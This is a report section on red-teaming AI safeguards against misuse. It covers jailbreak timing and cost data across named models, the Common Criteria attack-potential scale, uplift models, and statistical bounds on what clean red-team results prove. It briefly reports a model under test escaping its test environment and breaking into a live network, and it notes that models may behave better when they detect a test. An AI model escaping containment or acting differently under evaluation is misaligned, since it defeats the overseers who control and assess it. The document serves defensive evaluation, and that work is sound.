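Safeguards remain useful after L months. By then the developer will usually have released a stronger model, whose safeguards start a new period of protection. If every leading developer safeguards its new models, attackers who rely on open weights stay 4 to 7 months behind, and defenders can use the better models in the meantime to find and repair flaws. Many people who misuse a chatbot never set up their own model, and those who keep using the chatbot leave records that investigators can read.

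Some safeguards stay useful even after attackers get equally good models. Training that stops an agent from obeying instructions hidden in a web page protects the agent's user regardless of what other models are available. But refusing to explain a common hacking technique loses most of its value once attackers can get an equally good explanation from an open-weight model, and the refusal still inconveniences legitimate users.

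A developer should therefore do most of its jailbreak testing before release and in the first few months afterwards, because a universal jailbreak for hacking does much more damage in the second month than in the tenth. This reasoning applies only to hacking, since AISI measured nothing else and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A developer that relaxed its biology safeguards after seven months would be relying on a lag that AISI did not measure.

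### How earlier forecasts fared

One argument for testing against today's attackers is that nobody predicts this field well. The NCSC's forecasts are a fair test of that claim, because the NCSC uses fixed terms for likelihood and has access to classified intelligence.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast how AI would affect cyber attacks over the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to help most with deceiving people, and to give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network and beginners none. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and expected well-resourced groups to adopt them first. Most of this held up. The main error was about movement inside networks. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese state group using Claude for most of the tactical work of whole intrusions, though a state group is the kind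 of attacker the NCSC had expected to adopt advanced uses first. The forecast also assumed no major AI breakthrough, and the NCSC advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

The NCSC's forecast of May 2025 became outdated faster. The agency called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and said that skilled people would have to stay involved. Fourteen months later, an AI model under test discovered new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into a live network belonging to Hugging Face. Booz Allen, a consultancy that urges more spending on AI attack and defence, counts this as a complete autonomous attack in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). No criminal directed the model, but the incident shows that a model can carry out such an attack.

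On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%, so a single "unlikely" event doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But it does show the risk an owner takes by treating "unlikely" as "won't happen". The same forecast's most useful advice turned out to be that technical surprise was "likely".

AISI has had similar trouble. It shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, but two models then exceeded the new trend, and Zero Energy was beaten the first time it was used. Thesis9 reports that it has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. Most of the errors have been underestimates, so an owner who distrusts forecasts has little reason to assume that progress will be slower than predicted.

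Forecasts of harm also have to allow for the time attackers may take to use what models can do. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen a comparable rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had been increasing since September.

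The statements don't quite contradict each other, since the newly repaired flaws are different from the old weaknesses the attackers were using. But an owner who relied on published incidents to plan a test in early November would have missed a rise that had begun two months earlier.

The newest outlook, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, runs to 2028, and Whitehouse (2026) quotes its main judgements in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 Russia, China and other states will routinely use AI for hacking, and that someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. The NCSC is "almost certain" that many systems will remain vulnerable, and that attackers will worry less about losing access to a network because they can easily replace it.

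That last judgement should change how some red teams behave. Testers who play a spy usually try to stay hidden for weeks, because a real spy has a lot to lose. If a way in costs $168, some attackers will accept being thrown out and start again the next day. A test that imitates these attackers should measure how quickly defenders can remove an intruder several times in a row.

### Testing one lag ahead

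The forecasting record supports planning only a short time ahead. For the next 4 to 7 months, an owner hardly needs a forecast, because a closed model already exists that is about as good as what attackers will probably have by then. OpenAI offers approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests. A red team that uses it in December 2026 is a reasonable stand-in for a criminal with a good open-weight model in spring 2027.

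Using the better model costs little more, since a few hundred dollars of tokens is a small part of a red team's bill. But repairing everything it finds may be expensive, and money spent defending against next year's attackers leaves less for defending against this year's. The owner can run an ordinary open-weight model first and then the best closed one. Weaknesses that both models find need immediate repair, and those that only the closed model finds can wait a few weeks, but probably not until summer.

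No existing model can represent the attackers a system will face two years from now. Extending the 4.7-month trend over two years would multiply the length of the tasks a model can handle by more than 30, but that figure is not a sound basis for designing a test. The owner would do better to repeat the test about twice a year with the newest model. If a bank tests every three years, the minimum under the EU's rules, the gap between tests is at least five times as long as the lag before attackers get models as good as the best.

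Developers who publish weights don't have this option, so they have to leave a wide margin for error before release.

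## What a red-team result says about a real attacker

When a red team finishes, the system's owner knows how long the team worked and whether it succeeded, but also wants to know how long a criminal, a spy or an amateur would need. People who certify security products have long used a table of points to rate attackers and attacks on the same scale, and AI researchers have begun to try something similar with statistics.

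### Points for an attack

The Common Criteria is the international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. Evaluators rate each attack by its "attack potential", roughly the effort it takes. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Evaluators give each factor points, and the total determines the rating. Developers use the scale to say which attackers they expect, and evaluators use it to test whether the product resists those attackers.

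GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices, gives the lowest and highest scores for the factors other than equipment.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

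Suppose a team of experts breaks a product in under a week, using public documents and unlimited access. The attack scores 1 for time and 8 for expertise, or 9 before counting equipment. If the team had also needed the maker's critical secrets, the attack would score 20, and a leak of those secrets would bring it back to 9. A layman who needed more than six months, with public documents and unlimited access, would score 19. In this table, more time can therefore make up for less skill, but how many points each is worth is a matter of judgement.

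Smartcard evaluators score an attack in two parts, one for finding it and one for carrying it out. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) explains that they add the two scores because a complete attack needs both. Finding an attack scores 22 for time, expertise and knowledge if it takes experts more than four months and requires the most sensitive secrets. Carrying it out scores 3 if a layman can then repeat it in under a day from public instructions. The total is 25, but an attacker who downloads the instructions only has to do the part that scores 3.

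A published jailbreak works the same way, so for AI safeguards it is more useful to report the two scores separately than to add them. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic", but also notes that makers regularly patch connected devices, which they often can't do with smartcards. The maker of a closed AI model can also patch it.

### From a red team's hours to a misuser's patience

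*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct way to turn a red-team result into a claim about real attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. These novices have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt takes them more than two weeks.

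Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice attacker would need to ask. Each member of the red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many the model has answered for that person after each hour of work. This gives a curve for each tester, and the developer combines and extends these curves.

During this test, testers learn when they would have been banned but keep their accounts, because constant bans would leave too little time for finding jailbreaks. The developer adds a time penalty instead. A separate red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past identity checks, and experts estimate how long it would take to use illegal methods that the testers can't try.

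The developer then feeds the curve into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI adds. For any scenario, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success, where *p(t)* is the chance after *t* days of work and *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to work. The uplift is the harm expected with the safeguarded model minus the harm expected with no model.

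In this calculation, safeguards only delay the attacker. Suppose a novice needs answers to 200 requests to have a 10% chance of success, and can use five answers a day. Without safeguards, that takes 40 days. If the red team's curve shows that getting around the safeguards for 200 requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 100 days. If 40 out of 100 novices would persist for 40 days but only five for 100 days, the safeguards stop seven-eighths of those who would otherwise have reached a 10% chance. If 20 would persist for 100 days, the safeguards stop only half. The estimate therefore depends on how long terrorists would persist, which the red team can't measure.

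Clymer and colleagues have the developer hire testers who are better than novices, pay them well for success and give them at least the resources a novice would have. The time these testers take is then a lower limit on the time a novice would need. They don't try to work out how many novice hours equal one expert hour. Testers also see a score for each answer they submit, whereas a novice has to guess whether an answer is right. This cautious approach is sensible for novice attackers, but it wouldn't work for a state, because the developer couldn't be confident of hiring anyone better than the state's own attackers.

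Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month acts in time. The developer has that margin because the simulated attack takes a long time. They acknowledge that the method doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly, and they call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

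### What experts can add

Someone still has to estimate how many attackers there are and how persistent they are. In nine scenarios of AI-assisted hacking from the non-profit SaferAI, Murray and colleagues get such figures by asking experts and then combine them by simulation. A computer repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain quantity from the range the experts gave, calculates the harm, and reports the spread of results.

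If experts think that between 10 and 1,000 people will attempt an attack each year, and that each has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes per year ranges from 0.01 to 100. Most simulated results fall well inside those extremes, but the range is still too wide to settle a close decision. A red team can narrow one of the inputs. If testing lowered the highest plausible chance of success from 10% to 1%, the top of the range would fall from 100 successes to 10. Further testing of the same safeguard would not narrow the estimate of the number of attackers, for which the owner needs threat intelligence.

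### How long jailbreaks have taken

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological requests on the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

This is a roughly fortyfold increase, but both attacks are quick enough that they would earn the same points for time on the Common Criteria scale. The increase doesn't apply to everything a model refuses. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also said that times for different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer who quotes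 only the biology figure may therefore mislead readers about how hard it is to get help with hacking.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured cost in money instead. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The paper counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

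| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Only a lower limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Only a lower limit |

The expert's attacks were 12 times as likely to work on Grok as the random ones, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attacks, only more effectively, so an unskilled attacker with good software could find them too. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues consider them fair for comparing models, but not an estimate of what an attacker starting from nothing would pay.

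Even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 combinations could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks.

The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming". Comparing that total with AISI's seven hours requires knowing how the hours were divided. Three thousand hours could mean 300 volunteers who each tried for ten hours, or two specialists who worked for most of a year. The volunteers would cover more kinds of attack, while the specialists would reveal more about what a patient attacker could do.

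In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For an attack like this, the owner should report the number of queries, the computing cost and the number of accounts, as well as the time people spent.

### Comparing success rates

Many red teams report an attack success rate instead of hours. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily these rates can mislead. In one published comparison, a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method, GCG, on 31%. But Generation Exploitation was scored on the most promising of 392 answers per request, while GCG got only one answer. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

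Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a very crude attack. They asked an older model, Llama 2, each harmful question 50 times with no jailbreak. With the randomness of its answers set high, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the questions. In an earlier study, which judged success in a similar but not identical way, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model.

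The right number of tries depends on the attacker. Someone running an open-weight model at home can ask 392 times and keep the best answer, if they can recognise it. The success rate after 392 tries is irrelevant for a user whose account will be banned after three suspicious requests.

Grading mistakes can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers each beat half the time. An automated judge that is 80% accurate on both could still produce attack success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Before comparing this year's red-team result with last year's, an owner should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions on both versions.

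These problems matter less when the owner only wants to find weaknesses. One working jailbreak shows that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

### When one model attacks another

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied how an attack's success depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target. The researchers removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four automated methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 tries on each of 50 harmful requests. Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability by the share of questions a model got right on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

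Better models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If *A* is the attacker's exam score and *T* the target's, the gap between them is

gap = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(T / (1 − T))

and the typical success rate *s* follows from

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The logarithms stretch the ends of the scale, so moving from 95% to 98% counts for more than moving from 50% to 53%. Panfilov and colleagues assume a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. Their formula then gives these success rates.

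| Target's exam score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The formula also describes how a deployed system becomes easier to attack as attackers' models improve. If the target scores 80%, an equally capable attacker would succeed about one-third of the time, while an attacker scoring 90% would succeed 65% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

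A newer model's greater ability is weak evidence that it is safe. AISI found almost no relationship between ability and robustness in results from a public contest with human attackers. Ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI thinks a company's effort on defences matters much more. FAR.AI's results point the same way, since four leading models tested in the same month ranged from very easy to jailbreak to unbroken.

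The studies partly measured different things. Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker as well as the target, and their attackers were often weaker than the models they attacked. People in a contest can learn from one another and use tricks that the four automated methods lack. Even in Panfilov and colleagues' data, four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. The evidence is better for the attacker's side of the formula. If a red team's attacking model is weaker than the one real attackers have, its failures will make the target look safer than it is.

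### Three hundred hours without a break

Suppose a red team works for 300 hours and never gets through. The simplest way to interpret this is to assume that breaks arrive at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in 300 hours is then e^(−300λ), which is 5% when *λ* is about 0.01. The owner can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about one break per 100 hours.

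An attacker who works for *h* hours then has at most a 1 − e^(−0.01h) chance of success.

| Attacker's hours | Highest chance of a break that fits the test |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 24 | 21% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and the true chance could be zero. But 300 hours of expert work, which may cost a developer tens of thousands of dollars, can't rule out that an equally skilled attacker is more likely than not to succeed in two and a half working weeks. A hundred attackers who spend ten hours each and share what they find count as one attacker with 1,000 hours, and the test gives no reassurance against an attacker with that much time.

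A red team needs about 28 times as many hours as the attacker to keep the limit at 10%. For a criminal syndicate in RAND's OC3 category, with 4,800 hours, that means a clean test of about 136,000 hours, or 72 people working full-time for a year. Nobody is likely to pay for that, so confidence about such a group has to come partly from the system's design or from measures that limit the damage after a break.

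Short tests are even less reassuring. If an expert finds no break in 20 hours, the upper limit on their success rate is 0.15 breaks an hour. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker with 24 hours could have up to a 97% chance of success. Any reassurance about amateurs therefore depends almost entirely on the expert being more skilled than they are. If an amateur needs ten hours to do what the expert does in one, the upper limit on the amateur's chance of success in 24 hours falls to 30%.

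A single success is also weak evidence of the rate. If one expert breaks a system after seven hours, the average time for similar attempts could plausibly be from about two hours to 276. The factor of 40 between the 10 minutes and seven hours in AISI's comparison is therefore much less precise than it looks, but the comparison is still informative because breaking the second system also required a jailbreak that nobody had published.

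### Where the simple sum goes wrong

Testers don't find breaks at a constant rate. They spend their first hours learning how a filter behaves, and may then become much more dangerous or run out of ideas. If 30 people each tried for ten hours, nobody has seen what a tester can do in hour 50.

The owner can avoid this problem by counting campaigns. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial means starting from scratch with a different person. If *n* independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of success per campaign is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

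| How the 300 hours are divided | Highest chance of success for one more campaign of that length |
|---|---|
| 30 campaigns of 10 hours | 10% |
| 3 campaigns of 100 hours | 63% |
| 1 campaign of 300 hours | 95% |

The first two limits match those for 10-hour and 100-hour attackers, but they don't depend on a constant rate. They require only that the testers resemble the attackers and work for as long. The last row is bad news for a company that buys one long test of its network each year, because one failed campaign on its own barely limits the chance that the next will succeed.

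Differences in skill can raise or lower the limit. If an attacker works at a tenth of the red team's speed, 100 hours of attacking are equivalent to ten hours of testing, and the limit drops from 63% to 10%. An attacker with a better model or a bought jailbreak might work ten times as fast as the red team, in which case ten hours of attacking would be equivalent to 100 hours of testing.

Sharing affects how many people benefit more than whether anyone succeeds. At the limiting rate of 0.01, if a hundred people worked separately for ten hours each, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and on average nine or ten would. If they shared what worked, all hundred would benefit. Their attempts could also overlap, because many would start with the same jailbreaks from the same forum. Kaur applies a standard correction for such overlap in sets of test prompts. With groups of 25 similar prompts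 and a modest correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts count as about 294 independent ones. If attackers' hours overlapped to the same degree, the upper limit on the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds would still be about 95%.

Bans can make a large difference, but only if accounts are hard to replace. Suppose a developer bans each account after two hours of probing and a new one takes eight hours to get. A 100-hour attacker then gets only 20 hours of probing, which lowers the limit from 63% to 18%. If a reseller supplies a new account in ten minutes, the attacker gets about 92 hours and the limit rises to 60%. This is why Clymer and colleagues have a separate team measure how long it takes to get another account. The owner should repeat that measurement when the black market changes, even if the model hasn't changed.

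### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

A failed attack is good evidence of safety only if the same attack would probably have beaten an unsafe system. Kaur expresses this with two rates: how often a red-team campaign breaks systems with an unacceptable weakness, and how often it breaks acceptable ones. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a campaign is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A red team can therefore break almost every system it tests and still be poor at telling acceptable systems from unsafe ones.

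To estimate the first number, the owner needs a positive control, a system known to have the problem. For example, a developer could give the red team several versions of a model without saying which has a faulty filter. If the red team misses the fault half the time, finding nothing in the real product is much weaker reassurance. Kaur notes that AI companies often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against these models. A control can also make the red team look more capable than it is if the real model behaves better when it detects a test.

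For rare harms, one confirmed failure can be stronger evidence than many passes. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. In a test of 520 prompts, getting no harmful answers is stronger evidence than getting one if the higher rate is above roughly 0.13%, and weaker evidence if it is below that. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 prompts with no harmful answers when the higher rate is 1%, but about 46,000 when it is 0.01%. Random prompts are a very inefficient way to find the rarest failures, which is an argument for paying skilled people to look for them.

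The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts out thinking the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator needs evidence that multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 100. Three clean campaigns are enough if each multiplies the odds by nine, but it takes 12 if each multiplies them by only 1.5.
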